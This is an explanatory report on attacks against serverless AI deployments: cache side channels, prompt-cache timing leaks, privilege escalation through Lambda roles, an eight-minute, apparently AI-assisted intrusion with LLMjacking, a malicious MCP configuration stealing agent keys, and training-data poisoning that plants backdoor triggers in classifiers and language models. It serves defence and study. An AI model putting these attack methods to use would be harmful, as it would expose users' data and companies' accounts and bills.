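The experiments used simulated deployments and models on the researchers' own machines, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would succeed against a busy commercial gateway. Kong, another gateway, behaved similarly to LiteLLM when the researchers turned on a health-checking option that is off by default, and regular test requests to the deployments restored service after about nine seconds.

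The closest row in the taxonomy is again resource exhaustion, but it fits poorly. The attack with rejected requests exhausts only the attacker's own quota, and the victim loses access to working deployments with spare capacity. The attacker also does not need to share a physical machine with the victim, unlike a tenant who slows down a neighbour's function.

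## What leaks through reused environments and shared machines?

When calls reuse an environment, one call can leave data or code behind for the next, which puts the insurer's claimants at risk from one another. The insurer is also at risk from other cloud customers on the same machine, because their functions may use the same processor cache.

### A photograph left behind

Suppose the insurer adds a feature that draws a box around the damage and returns the marked photograph. The handler saves each incoming photograph to the temporary disk as "photo.jpg", then opens that file and marks it. If it can't decode a photograph, it records an error and continues.

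A claimant sends a picture of her car in front of her house. The next caller sends a corrupt file. The handler can't decode the file, so it never overwrites "photo.jpg", and it returns the marked picture of the claimant's car and house to that caller.

A global variable can cause similar trouble. AWS explains that a single process handles successive calls in an environment, so a variable defined outside the handler keeps its value from one call to the next. The insurer relies on this to keep its model in memory. But the developer might also store the current policy number in a global variable that the handler updates only when a request includes a policy number. When a request arrives without one, the service uses the previous claimant's number and writes the result to the wrong record.

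The caller can't choose whose photograph comes back. Late at night, when one environment may be handling all the traffic, a corrupt file will probably reach the environment that served the last claimant. During the hailstorm, it could reach any of 30 environments. An attacker who doesn't care who the victims are could send a corrupt file every minute and keep every photograph that comes back.

AWS warns that leftover data may persist for hours. It recommends that functions delete their temporary files, recalculate any state on each call and keep sensitive data out of the reused environment. The insurer could give each photograph a random file name, delete it afterwards and stop when a file won't decode. These precautions take almost no effort, but they work only if everyone who edits the function follows them. An imported library may also keep a cache that the insurer's developers don't know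 about.

### Code that outlives the call

Leftover code is more dangerous than leftover data. Suppose the insurer's image library has a flaw that lets a malformed picture run the attacker's instructions. The attacker uses the flaw to replace the resizing routine in memory with one that also sends each picture to an outside address. The altered code stays active until the environment ends, as in the experiment by Pathade and colleagues.

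The insurer would have trouble noticing. The code package it uploaded to AWS is unchanged, so scanning the package reveals nothing, and claimants still get correct answers. Meanwhile, a busy environment that takes 0.3 seconds per photograph handles 12,000 an hour.

The attacker controls only that environment, though. Each new environment loads a clean copy of the library, so during the hailstorm the attacker sees the photographs from one environment in 30 unless they repeat the attack. The insurer can remove the altered code by publishing a new version of the function and sending all requests to it, because AWS never reuses an environment for a different version. But this doesn't fix the image library, so the attacker could return straight away.

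Cleanup between calls is better at removing leftover data, such as photographs, than at stopping planted code. The wrapper in Serverless AI Shield clears memory and temporary files, but if it runs in the same process as the handler, code that already controls that process could disable it.

### Keeping claimants apart

Cloud providers promise to keep their customers apart. AWS promises never to reuse an environment for a different customer. Google Cloud's *Security design overview* describes a virtual-machine boundary around each Cloud Run instance (Google's term for an execution environment). Google Cloud's *Cloud Run for multi-tenant platforms running untrusted code* claims strict isolation between instances, whether they belong to the same service or to different projects. These promises don't cover two claimants whose photographs pass through the same instance.

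Lambda's tenant isolation mode, introduced in November 2025, can separate the claimants (AWS, 2025). The "tenants" here are the insurer's users, not AWS's customers. Each request carries a tenant identifier, and Lambda runs the request only in environments assigned to that tenant. In AWS's demonstration, a function counts its calls in a global variable, and the count reaches two for one tenant but starts again at one for another.

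If each claimant has their own identifier and sends one photograph, every call is a cold start. At AWS's prices and with the cold-start time from Pathade and colleagues, processing 10,000 such photographs on a 2 GB function would cost about $4.41, compared with 10 cents for warm calls without isolation. The insurer can afford that, but claimants would wait 3.2 seconds instead of 0.3. The isolation mode suits the partner garages better, because a garage that sends many pictures can reuse its own warm environments.

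AWS also lists restrictions on the mode. It doesn't work with a function's built-in web address, so the insurer would have to put a gateway in front of the function. It also doesn't work with environments initialised in advance, and it allows only 2,500 isolated environments, active or idle, for every 1,000 concurrent executions. Most importantly, all tenants share one execution role, so code planted through one garage's picture could still use the function's permissions to read other garages' pictures from the upload bucket.

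Newer products offer stronger separation for applications that run code their developers didn't write. InfoQ (2026) describes Lambda MicroVMs, which give each user session its own virtual machine and preserve its state for up to eight hours. IT Brief describes sandboxes inside Cloud Run that discard all file changes when they finish, block outbound connections by default and have no access to the service's environment variables. In Google's example, starting, running and stopping a sandbox took 500 milliseconds on average, which is longer than the insurer's entire warm call even without the time to load a model. The insurer could use a sandbox only to decode each picture, then pass just the pixels to the classifier outside it. An attacker who exploited the image library would then control a sandbox that shuts down after the picture is decoded.

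Some cheaper arrangements increase sharing. AWS advertises that Lambda Managed Instances can process several requests at once in one environment. If the policy number were stored in a global variable there, one claimant's request could overwrite it while another's was still in progress, even if both requests were well formed.

### Getting onto the same machine

Another company can steal a secret from the insurer through shared hardware only if its function runs on the same machine as the insurer's. The company must then identify the insurer's function, measure that function's effect on the hardware and work out the secret from the measurements. The first obstacle is the cloud provider's scheduler, the software that assigns functions to machines.

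*Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can study a scheduler using ordinary function calls. To tell machines apart, the researchers had their functions read a processor counter that starts when the machine boots. If the counter ticks two billion times a second, a reading of 172.8 trillion means the machine booted 24 hours ago. Two functions that calculate the same boot time are probably on the same machine.

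In a test of Azure Functions' pay-per-use plan in one region, a single function reached at most four machines, even with about 100 calls a second. Functions in the same application tended to share machines, while functions in separate applications ran on different ones. An attacker could therefore reach many machines by creating many small applications.

The researchers created 64 single-function applications and sent bursts of calls to them. Over five runs, they reached an average of 230 machines per run, compared with 256 if every function had reached four separate machines. Every run reached at least one machine running the victim's function, with an average of 1.8 per run. All the Azure experiments together cost the attacker less than $25.

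The researchers owned both accounts, and the victim's function also reported its boot time, so they could check for a match. A real attacker couldn't get the boot time from the insurer's function, so they would have functions on 230 machines without knowing which of them also ran the insurer's.

Shao and colleagues demonstrated co-location but didn't try to steal anything. Microsoft didn't classify the finding as a vulnerability and pointed to its existing defences against side channels. Shao and colleagues reply that those defences don't address the scheduler. Microsoft's position is defensible because co-location reveals nothing by itself, but it leaves customers dependent on the other defences if an attacker can reach their machines for only $25.

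### Would a different scheduler help?

Random placement is a poor defence because an attacker who runs enough functions will eventually land on most machines. Predictable placement can be just as bad. In simulations of a scheduler that groups functions by the software packages they use, an attacker could land on the victim's machine almost every time by copying the victim's packages.

Shao and colleagues propose a scheduler called Double-Dip. It puts a new function on a machine that the same customer already uses, if there is room, and otherwise chooses the machine with the fewest different customers. This keeps an attacker's functions together instead of spreading them across the cloud. The researchers simulated 100 machines and compared Double-Dip with Helper, a scheduler that imitates part of Google Cloud Run's behaviour. These are the shares of simulations in which the attacker reached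 the victim's machine:

| Attacker accounts | Helper | Double-Dip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.5% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 20.3% |
| 30 | 100% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 30.6% |

The improvement reduces speed only slightly. On a test cluster of 50 machines, the proportion of warm starts under the heaviest load was within 0.39% of Helper's. But an attacker with 50 accounts still succeeded nearly a third of the time, and the distillation campaigns against Anthropic allegedly used thousands of accounts.

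*Kumo* (Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for security questions of this kind and models 512 machines with 200 ordinary customers. In 20 runs under Double-Dip, the attacker never reached the victim's machine. This doesn't confirm the earlier result, because *Kumo* uses the name for a different placement rule. Its version avoids machines that have recently hosted the same customer, which spreads a customer's functions out, whereas the original gathers them together.

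A company has to rent a whole machine to guarantee separation from other customers. Shao and colleagues priced a service with 30 million requests a year, each needing 2 GB of memory for 200 milliseconds. The service would cost $17.18 a month on Lambda and at least $323.28 on a dedicated AWS machine. The corresponding Azure prices are $33.30 and $444.03. A dedicated machine also has a fixed capacity, so it may not cope with a sudden surge in requests.

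### Reading a secret from the processor cache

An attacker on the same machine as the victim can try Prime+Probe, an attack on the processor's cache. The cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data. It has many sets, each with a fixed number of slots, and the address of a piece of data determines which set it can occupy. Functions running on different cores of a processor usually share its largest cache.

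Suppose a cache set has four slots. The attacker fills all four with their own data (the "prime" step), waits briefly, then reads the four items again and times the reads (the "probe" step). If nobody else has used the set, the items are still in the cache, and each read might take 50 processor cycles, or 200 in total. If the victim has used the set, the victim's data has pushed out one of the attacker's items. Fetching that item from main memory might take 250 cycles, for a total of 400. The attacker can't see the victim's data but knows that the victim used that set.

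This reveals a secret only if the victim's program uses memory differently depending on the secret. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, by Zhao and colleagues, targeted a program that processes a secret number one binary digit at a time. In the version they tested, the program used a particular cache set at the start of each step, and again halfway through if the digit was 0. An attacker who counted two, one, one and two uses in four successive steps could read the digits 0110.

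This is much harder on a shared cloud machine than the example suggests. The processors that Zhao and colleagues attacked on Google's Cloud Run had up to 57,344 cache sets. Other activity touched each set about 11.5 times a millisecond, around 40 times the rate on a quiet machine in their laboratory. The attacker also has to find out which of their own addresses fall into each set. The best earlier method would have needed 14.6 hours to do this for the whole cache, but a Cloud Run request can last at most an hour. The researchers' new method took 2.4 minutes.

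An attacker who knows which published library the victim uses needs to check only 896 of the cache sets. The attacker sends requests to the victim's service and looks for a set whose use matches the timing pattern of the victim's program. Finding such a set took 6.1 seconds on average. The same search could also help an attacker confirm that the victim is on the machine, a problem the Azure study leaves unsolved.

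The secret was a nonce, a random number that a program uses to create a single digital signature. An attacker who learns part of the nonce from each of several signatures can calculate the private signing key. Zhao and colleagues tried the attack on 52 pairs of co-located containers and found a signal in 47. From those 47 victims, they recovered a median of 81% (average 68%) of the nonce's 571 bits, and about 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. The attack took about 19 seconds after co-location.

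The researchers attacked only their own containers, which ran OpenSSL 1.0.1e, an outdated cryptographic library with a known weakness. Well-written modern cryptographic code avoids memory access patterns that depend on the key, so this attack would not work on it. The experiment still matters because Amazon's security documentation for its rented virtual machines had dismissed cache attacks of this kind as impractical. The results show that noise from other customers doesn't reliably protect a vulnerable program, but they don't establish that an attacker can steal a model or a claimant's photograph.

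### Can a similar attack read a model's input?

An attacker using Prime+Probe on the insurer's classifier would learn little about the car, because the model does nearly the same calculation on every photograph and so uses memory in nearly the same way. The pattern of memory use might show what kind of model is running, as Pathade and colleagues claim to have found.

Some language model servers save work by skipping neurons that are inactive for the current token. This makes them more exposed, because they read different parts of the model for different tokens. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) used these differences to recover both prompts and answers from a model inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware protects even from the cloud provider's own software.

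The attacker in this study controls the host system and could be a dishonest provider or someone who has broken into the provider's software. The attacker can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, but can temporarily block parts of it and see when the virtual machine tries to access them. This reveals which of the monitored neurons are active. For each position in the text, the attacker then tries the most likely words on their own copy of the public model until one activates the same neurons.

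Monitoring 100 neurons in the model's first layer was enough to recover text that scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts in which 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a user might not notice. The model ran on ordinary processors with a server called PowerInfer, which skips some neurons. A server that doesn't skip neurons wouldn't have this particular leak. The attack also requires control of the host, so an ordinary customer sharing the machine couldn't carry it out.

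Confidential computing is still useful against a provider that tries to read memory directly. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) uses Intel's version to protect a client's text and a company's private additions to a public model. The client and the company each check cryptographic evidence of which software is running before sending any secrets. In tests with 400 dialogues, the protected service produced exactly the same output as ordinary inference.

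The protected service took 0.94% longer, but Li and colleagues ran both versions inside the same protected virtual machine, so this figure includes the slowdown from their additional checks but not from the confidential computing hardware. They also exclude side channels and denial of service from their threat model.

Serverless hosting adds a practical difficulty, because a client can't inspect an environment that the platform hasn't started yet. Li and colleagues describe an earlier system, SeSeMI (2024), in which a separate key service does this inspection. The service holds the keys of the model's owner and users, and connects their permissions to each new environment.

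### Prompt caches

Users who share a language model server's key-value cache can learn about each other's prompts from response times, without measuring any hardware. The server returns the first word of output sooner when the beginning of a prompt is already in the cache, so a fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same beginning.

Suppose the insurer offers claimants a chat assistant, and one of them writes, "My policy number is", followed by ten digits. Guessing the whole number at once would take up to ten billion attempts. But if each token covers two digits and an attacker can tell from the timing whether each token is right, they can guess the number two digits at a time. Each pair takes at most 100 guesses, so the whole number takes at most 500.

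Real attacks need more requests because timings are noisy and ordinary text has more possibilities. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of earlier attacks. PromptPeek reportedly recovered whole prompts with a 95% success rate, using 148 to 306 requests per token, which would be 29,600 to 61,200 requests for a 200-token message. EarlyBird succeeded 89% of the time with about 113 requests per token.

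Chu and colleagues report that cached entries last five minutes for Anthropic's Claude, five to ten minutes for OpenAI and hours to days for DeepSeek. An attacker who had five minutes to recover the 200-token message would have to send at least 99 requests a second. Short secrets in a predictable position, such as policy numbers, are therefore more vulnerable than long letters. A provider that uses a cache doesn't necessarily share it between customers.

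*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou et al., 2026) measured when the timing difference is large enough to exploit. The difference grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and was negligible for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. It shrinks on faster GPUs and almost disappears on a busy server, where requests spend more time in the queue than they save in computation. An attacker would therefore do best against a large model when the server is quiet.

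They also scanned collections of real prompts and found personal information in 19% to 76% of them, depending on the collection. A language model that tried to fill in the hidden details succeeded in up to 52.5% of cases. That test measures how guessable the details are, not how often a timing attack would recover them. The highest percentage also comes from a collection of training exercises that often mention public figures, so it is weak evidence of how much private information is at risk.

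The simplest reliable defence is to give each user a separate cache. In tests by Chu and colleagues, separate caches increased the wait for the first word by 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Delaying the fast replies would also hide the timing difference, but users would lose much of the benefit of the cache.

SafeKV, designed by Chu and colleagues, is one of two newer defences that try to share only safe text. It treats new text as private until a background check finds nothing sensitive in it. This reduced the extra wait that separate caches cause by up to 40.58%. The check can miss sensitive text, such as a confidential project name that looks like ordinary words, so SafeKV also monitors for bursts of requests that look like guessing and makes the affected text private again.

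CacheSolidarity records who first used each section of text, without analyzing its meaning, and flags the section when another user sends it. It then stops requests from reusing cached results beyond the flagged section, so an attacker can't keep extending a correct guess. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more reuse than with separate caches and up to 30% less delay. An attacker may still learn that an initial guess was right, which could be enough if the guess contains the whole secret.

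The insurer could get most of the benefit more simply by sharing cached results only for its own instructions, which are the same for everyone, and keeping claimants' messages separate. If it runs the model on its own inference endpoint, it can configure this itself, and only its own users share the server. With a hosted model, the provider decides how widely to share the cache, and the other users may be customers of unrelated companies. The photograph classifier has no prompt cache, so this leak doesn't affect it.

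### Slow neighbours

A function can also harm its neighbours by using too much of a shared machine's resources. Lambda limits each environment's processor time and memory, and Firecracker limits its disk and network traffic. AWS's list of isolation technologies doesn't include a similar limit on the shared processor cache or the connection to main memory. Without one, a function that constantly reads large amounts of data from memory could slow its neighbours while staying within its limits.

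The 4.7-fold slowdown that Pathade and colleagues reported would do little harm if it affected only one of the insurer's 30 busy environments, because the slowed environment would process fewer than one in 100 photographs. A company whose function runs in a single environment would be much worse off, since every call would be slow. Lambda charges for running time, so the company would also pay about 4.7 times as much for each call, excluding the small request fee.

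An attacker could instead try to overload many of the provider's machines at once. Shao and colleagues simulated this in *Kumo*, with a cloud that was close to full capacity before the attack. When the attacker sent more requests, machines ran out of room and began to reject the victim's requests. Allowing longer queues reduced rejections but made the remaining requests wait longer. Adding machines also helped, with diminishing returns.

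The paper contradicts itself on whether the scheduler matters in this attack. Its discussion claims that the scheduler makes little difference to denial of service once machines are overloaded. But in its experiments, the victim lost no requests under Kumo's version of Double-Dip, even during the heaviest attack, while Helper rejected noticeably more as the attack grew. These results suggest that spreading the load can protect the victim, at least while the cloud as a whole has spare capacity.

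## How does a stolen credential become control of the account?

An intruder who steals a cloud credential can often gain far more access than the credential itself grants. Functions make this easier because each one has an execution role, and anyone who can change a function's code can act with that role. The intruder doesn't need to craft a photograph or share a physical machine with the victim.

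### Borrowing a function's role

Suppose the insurer hires a contractor to improve the step that resizes photographs. The contractor's account can change the classifier's code and run it, but can't open the bucket where partner garages upload their photographs, although the classifier's execution role can. If the contractor replaces the handler with code that reads the bucket, Lambda runs that code with the execution role's permissions and returns the photographs in the reply. A thief with the contractor's access key can do the same. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining permissions that nobody intended to give.

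AWS has a safeguard against a similar trick. Before anyone attaches a role to a new resource, AWS checks that they hold a permission called PassRole, which stops people from giving powerful roles to code they control. As Plerion (2026) explains, an existing function already has its role, so AWS makes no such check when the code changes. A person's real reach is therefore:

own permissions + execution roles of all functions whose code they can change and run

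If an account can edit every function, its owner has the combined permissions of all those functions' roles. Datadog flags this setting as an escalation risk. The company may not know about some of the functions. For example, Tenable points out that Amplify, an AWS toolkit for building apps, uses Lambda behind the scenes to customise how users log in.

An intruder can gain more access by role chaining, which means using one role to take on another. If the classifier's role can take on a deployment role, and the deployment role can take on an administrator's, an intruder in the classifier can take control of the account in two steps. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that each person and function should have only the permissions they need.

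### Escalation paths in published applications

In *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for ways an intruder could take over an account through applications that customers can install from the official AWS and Alibaba Cloud repositories. Their program looks for functions with permissions known to be dangerous, then checks whether controlling one function would be enough to take over the account.

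One AWS application had six functions that shared a role with permission to assume any other role in the account. AWS acknowledged the problem and gave it a high-severity entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. Each AWS role also has a trust policy listing who may assume it, so an administrator's role is exposed only if its trust policy accepts the shared role or the account as a whole.

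Another AWS application had a function that could create new functions and give them any role. An intruder who controlled that function could create one with the first application's powerful role, without touching the first application. Installing both applications would therefore give a customer's account an escalation path that a review of either one alone could miss.

The researchers also describe how an attack can spread between accounts through Lambda layers, which are packages of shared code that a function loads when it starts. An intruder who controls one account can publish a malicious layer, and the layer's code runs in any function that uses it. This is harder because someone in the second account must first attach the layer to a function.

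The program flagged 26 of 308 AWS applications and 2 of 55 from Alibaba Cloud, or about 8% overall. Developers confirmed 12 of the 28. The AWS sample included only applications with custom permissions and more than ten deployments, so 8% isn't the rate for serverless applications in general. Liu and colleagues also assume that the intruder already controls one function and don't estimate how often that happens.

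### The intrusion of 28 November 2025

In one real intrusion, an attacker gained admin access to an AWS account in eight minutes by editing a function. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs the attack from CloudTrail, the AWS log of actions in an account. Brucato and Clark work for Sysdig, which sells products that detect this kind of attack, and their article lists the product rules that apply. They don't name the victim or publish the full logs.

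The intruder searched for S3 buckets with the kind of names that AI tools commonly use, and found an access key in public ones. These buckets held documents for AI models to consult when answering questions. Public buckets of AI data may be fairly common. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a 2025 Tenable report in which 14% of organisations using Bedrock had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one bucket of AI training data, although a bucket without an explicit block isn't necessarily public.

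The key belonged to a user account that the company had probably created to run hosted models through Lambda functions. The user account had no administrator rights, but it could view resources across the AWS account, change functions' code and settings, and make limited use of Bedrock.

Six minutes into the attack, the intruder tried to assume several roles whose names suggested administrative privileges. The attempts on "admin" and "Administrator" failed. According to the article's timeline, the attempts on "sysadmin" and "netadmin" succeeded, but another passage in the article describes them as failures.

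The intruder then replaced the code of an existing function whose execution role had administrator rights. The new code created an access key for another user. The first user the intruder chose had "admin" in the name but wasn't an administrator, so the intruder changed the code and tried again. The intruder also raised the function's time limit from three seconds to 30 so that the code could finish. Eight minutes after the theft, the function returned an administrator's key in its ordinary reply, so the intruder didn't need an outside server to receive it.

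Three minutes later, the intruder used that key to create a new administrator. Over the next hour and 40 minutes, they copied stored secrets, logs, functions' source code and internal files. They also made just 13 calls to at least nine hosted models. They tried five times to start a top-end GPU machine and failed because AWS had none available, then started a less powerful one listed at $32.77 an hour, or about $23,600 a month. They shut it down after five minutes, for unknown reasons, when it had cost less than $3. The intruder lost access one hour and 51 minutes after finding the key.

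Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the attack. Five were users, and 14 were sessions in which the intruder took on one of six roles. Spreading the work across these identities made the intruder harder to track, and the victim had to close off every one to end the intrusion. In some sessions, the intruder took on a role only to reach another.

Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports AWS's statement that its services operated as designed and that misconfigured buckets caused the breach. The buckets explain how the intruder got in, but the intruder gained further access because a user with modest permissions could edit a function that had an administrator's role, which was also the customer's mistake.

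### Placing the stages in the taxonomy

The access column below gives what the intruder knew when each stage began.

| Stage | Surface | Access | Impact | Row in the taxonomy's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a key from a public bucket | Infrastructure | Black-box | Confidentiality | None |
| Lists users, functions and models | Infrastructure | Black-box, plus the key | Confidentiality | None |
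| Edits a function to get an administrator's key | Infrastructure, by way of a function | Gray-box | Integrity | IAM privilege escalation |
| Takes on further roles | Infrastructure | Gray-box | Integrity | IAM privilege escalation |
| Creates a new administrator | Infrastructure | Gray-box | Integrity | None |
| Copies secrets, logs and files | Infrastructure | Gray-box | Confidentiality | None |
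| Runs hosted models | Infrastructure | Gray-box | Mainly cost | None; resource exhaustion is nearest |
| Starts a GPU machine | Infrastructure | Gray-box | Mainly cost | None; resource exhaustion is nearest |

Six of the eight stages have no row of their own in Pathade and colleagues' table. Pathade and colleagues mention the theft of deployment keys as a way to compromise a CI/CD pipeline, but the matching row covers only code inserted during the build. The theft fits better in MITRE's ATLAS, which has a "Credential Access" category that, according to *OllamaDrama* (2026), includes extracting credentials from AI components to reach the wider system.

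The access column also omits the permission that made the attack possible, because it covers only an adversary's knowledge. The stolen key gave the intruder permission to edit the function.

### Did the intruder use a language model?

The logs record which identity took each action and when, but not who or what wrote the intruder's code. Brucato and Clark infer that the intruder used language models throughout the attack, both to write code and to make decisions.

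Some of the article's evidence that the intruder used AI is weak. It cites the speed of the attack, the code's Serbian comments and its thorough error handling. A skilled person with a prepared script could have worked as fast, especially since this escalation method was already public. The intruder also tried to enter accounts outside the victim's organisation, including one numbered 123456789012, which the article treats as a likely AI hallucination. AWS uses that number as a sample in its documentation, so a person could have copied it.

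A script for setting up the GPU machine is better evidence because it tried to download training code from an Anthropic repository that doesn't exist, which is a typical language model error and an odd thing for a person to invent. A model probably wrote the script, but that doesn't show that a model chose the intruder's next move. The victim's mistakes would have been just as dangerous either way. Shane Barney of Keeper Security, another security company, told Hackread that AI added no new method of attack here and only "removes hesitation".

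### LLMjacking

The intruder's 13 model calls were a small case of LLMjacking, the use of stolen cloud access to run hosted language models at the victim's expense. Sysdig described the practice in May 2024 and has since reported an underground market for such access. In an early report, Permiso found that some attackers were using hijacked models to power sexual role-play chatbots. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reproduces FortiGuard Labs' account of a later case, in which someone used an administrator's key to create a new identity, subscribed it to models on AWS's marketplace and began running them.

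*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a much larger case from May 2026, based on a report by the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker had a long-term access key for a cloud identity that the cloud provider at first blocked from using models. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker raised the identity's permissions to administrator level and submitted the form required to unlock the models. They then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limits slowed them.

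The requests varied in length and used several models and regions, and many appeared to come from the attacker's own customers. CrowdStrike doesn't report what they cost. If every request had succeeded and cost the same as a request to Ergo with 2,000 input and 500 output tokens, the two minutes of requests would have cost $700. Without rate limits, an hour at that pace would have cost $21,000.

CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from cost harvesting, in which the attacker runs models to inflate the victim's bill. Cost harvesting is similar to denial of wallet, but uses a stolen credential. An LLMjacker wants the models' answers, and the bill is a side effect. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) also lists exhausted quotas and disrupted operations among the possible harms. If an attacker uses up the insurer's quota, the letter-reading function stops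 working, which is a loss of availability.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of victims. Techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the ATLAS techniques CrowdStrike observed from July 2025 to June 2026. Techniques in the "Impact" category, most commonly cost harvesting, made up another 8%. These are shares of what one security company saw, so they don't measure how many companies lost money or how much.

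Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately leaked working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. GBHackers reports that attackers began probing the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine at the fastest. Some then tried to run hosted models.

Attackers also look for credentials inside running AI software. SiliconANGLE reports that one of CrowdStrike's decoy systems captured a malicious configuration for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. The configuration was meant to read another program's environment variables and send configuration data to an outside address. Software that runs AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) often keeps its keys in environment variables, as Lambda functions do. The capture does not show that the attack has worked against a hosted agent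 service.

### Which controls would have helped?

A narrow execution role would have helped most in the November attack. If the intruder had edited a function with only the permissions the insurer's classifier needs, they could still have read the model and every uploaded photograph and altered results in the database. That would have been a serious breach, but they wouldn't have got an administrator's key from the function.

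The audits of excess permissions show that companies struggle to keep roles narrow. *ALPS* proposes a tool that works out which permissions a function's code needs and uses a language model to write the matching policy. Someone still has to approve each change. If the tool updated the policy automatically whenever the code changed, an intruder's code could obtain whatever permissions it appeared to need.

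Liu and colleagues argue that least privilege can't fully solve the problem, because an intruder can also exploit permissions that a function needs. One application they flagged exists to attach layers to a customer's other functions, so it can't work without permission to change them. They still mostly recommend applying least privilege more strictly, by naming the exact resources each permission covers and not sharing powerful roles between functions. They also suggest checking for escalation paths before each release, which is practical because their program checked 200 applications in about two and a half minutes. However, Datadog catalogued 65 ways to escalate privileges in AWS, including 27 that none of the existing open-source tools it evaluated detected.

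The victim could also have stopped the intruder from using this function by allowing only the deployment system to update code, and only in named functions. It would have had to restrict changes to a function's settings as well, because someone who can attach a layer can add code without replacing the handler. Brucato and Clark recommend directing users' requests to a fixed version of each function. That would protect the insurer's claimants from altered code, but an intruder who can call the newest version directly could still use the function's role.

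Short-lived credentials are less dangerous if stolen. A key that expires after an hour is probably useless by the time someone finds it in a storage bucket, but an hour is enough for an attacker who steals it while it still works. Intruders can use a stolen long-term key to generate temporary credentials, which Datadog notes are harder to trace back to the original identity.

A company that has switched to short-lived credentials can treat any use of a long-term key as suspicious. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes an alert that is triggered when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then run one within 15 minutes. An intruder who uses a role session wouldn't trigger it.

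Model allow-lists limit which hosted models an account can run. An organisation with several AWS accounts can set the list centrally, and even an administrator of one account can't override it. The November intruder controlled only one account in a larger organisation, so a central list would have blocked any models the company didn't use. A similar rule could have blocked the GPU machine. An allow-list doesn't stop an intruder from running the approved models, so the company also needs low quotas.

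Invocation logs record the prompts sent to hosted models and the responses. The November intruder checked that this logging was off before running any models, so having it on might have deterred them. It wouldn't have blocked the calls, and an administrator could have turned it off again. CloudTrail recorded the 13 calls even without invocation logging, so the main benefit of invocation logs is to show what an intruder used the models for.

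Any alert can leave too little time to respond. Elastic's *AWS IAM Sensitive Operations via Lambda Execution Role* (2026) describes an alert for functions that create users, issue keys or grant permissions. The insurer's classifier never needs to do any of these, so there would be few false alarms. In the November attack, such an alert would have come about eight minutes in, three minutes before the intruder created the new administrator. An automatic response could have revoked the key in that time, but an engineer who had to read the alert first would probably have been too late.

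## How do attacks enter before deployment?

The November intruder changed a function that was already in use. An attacker can also corrupt a function before the insurer deploys it, because other people supply much of what goes into it.

### From training photographs to a running function

Suppose the insurer trained its classifier on 20,000 photographs, many of them from partner garages. It started from ResNet-50, downloaded from a public hub, and installed Python libraries from PyPI, the public Python Package Index. It packages the classifier as a container image built on a ready-made base image. Its smaller functions, such as those that read letters and make payments, are zip files that share a Lambda layer. An automated pipeline builds and deploys everything.

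An outsider's material can enter at six points:

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | When the damage appears |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples, and usually their labels | When the finished model meets a trigger, perhaps months later |
| Pre-trained model | The model file, or the name under which the insurer downloads it | On loading if the file runs code, or later if the model has a hidden trigger |
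| Software package | A package the insurer installs, or a name its developers might confuse with one | During installation, or when Python starts or imports the package |
| Shared layer | The account that publishes the layer, or a library inside it | When a function that uses the layer starts |
| Container image | The publisher's registry account, or a similar image name | When the pipeline or the platform starts the image |
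| Build system | A tool the pipeline runs, or the pipeline's credentials | During the build, and again in whatever it deploys |

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something its owner didn't intend. A dishonest garage could send the insurer 200 photographs of scratched cars, each with a small yellow sticker on the windscreen, and report every car as a write-off. If the insurer takes its labels from the garages' reports, the classifier may learn that the sticker means "write-off". It would still do well in tests on ordinary photographs, because none of them shows the sticker. Months later, anyone who knew about the sticker could put one on a scratched car and claim for a write-off.

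This is a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) describes triggers ranging from a white square in the corner of an image to changes too faint to see. Poisoning can also lower a model's overall accuracy, but the insurer would be more likely to notice that.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

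The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size tested with 250. Souly and colleagues measured its success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered an increase of 50 a noticeable deterioration in the text, and the successful attacks produced increases of more than 200.

The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, which had about 12 billion tokens. If the largest model had needed the same share as the smallest, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents.

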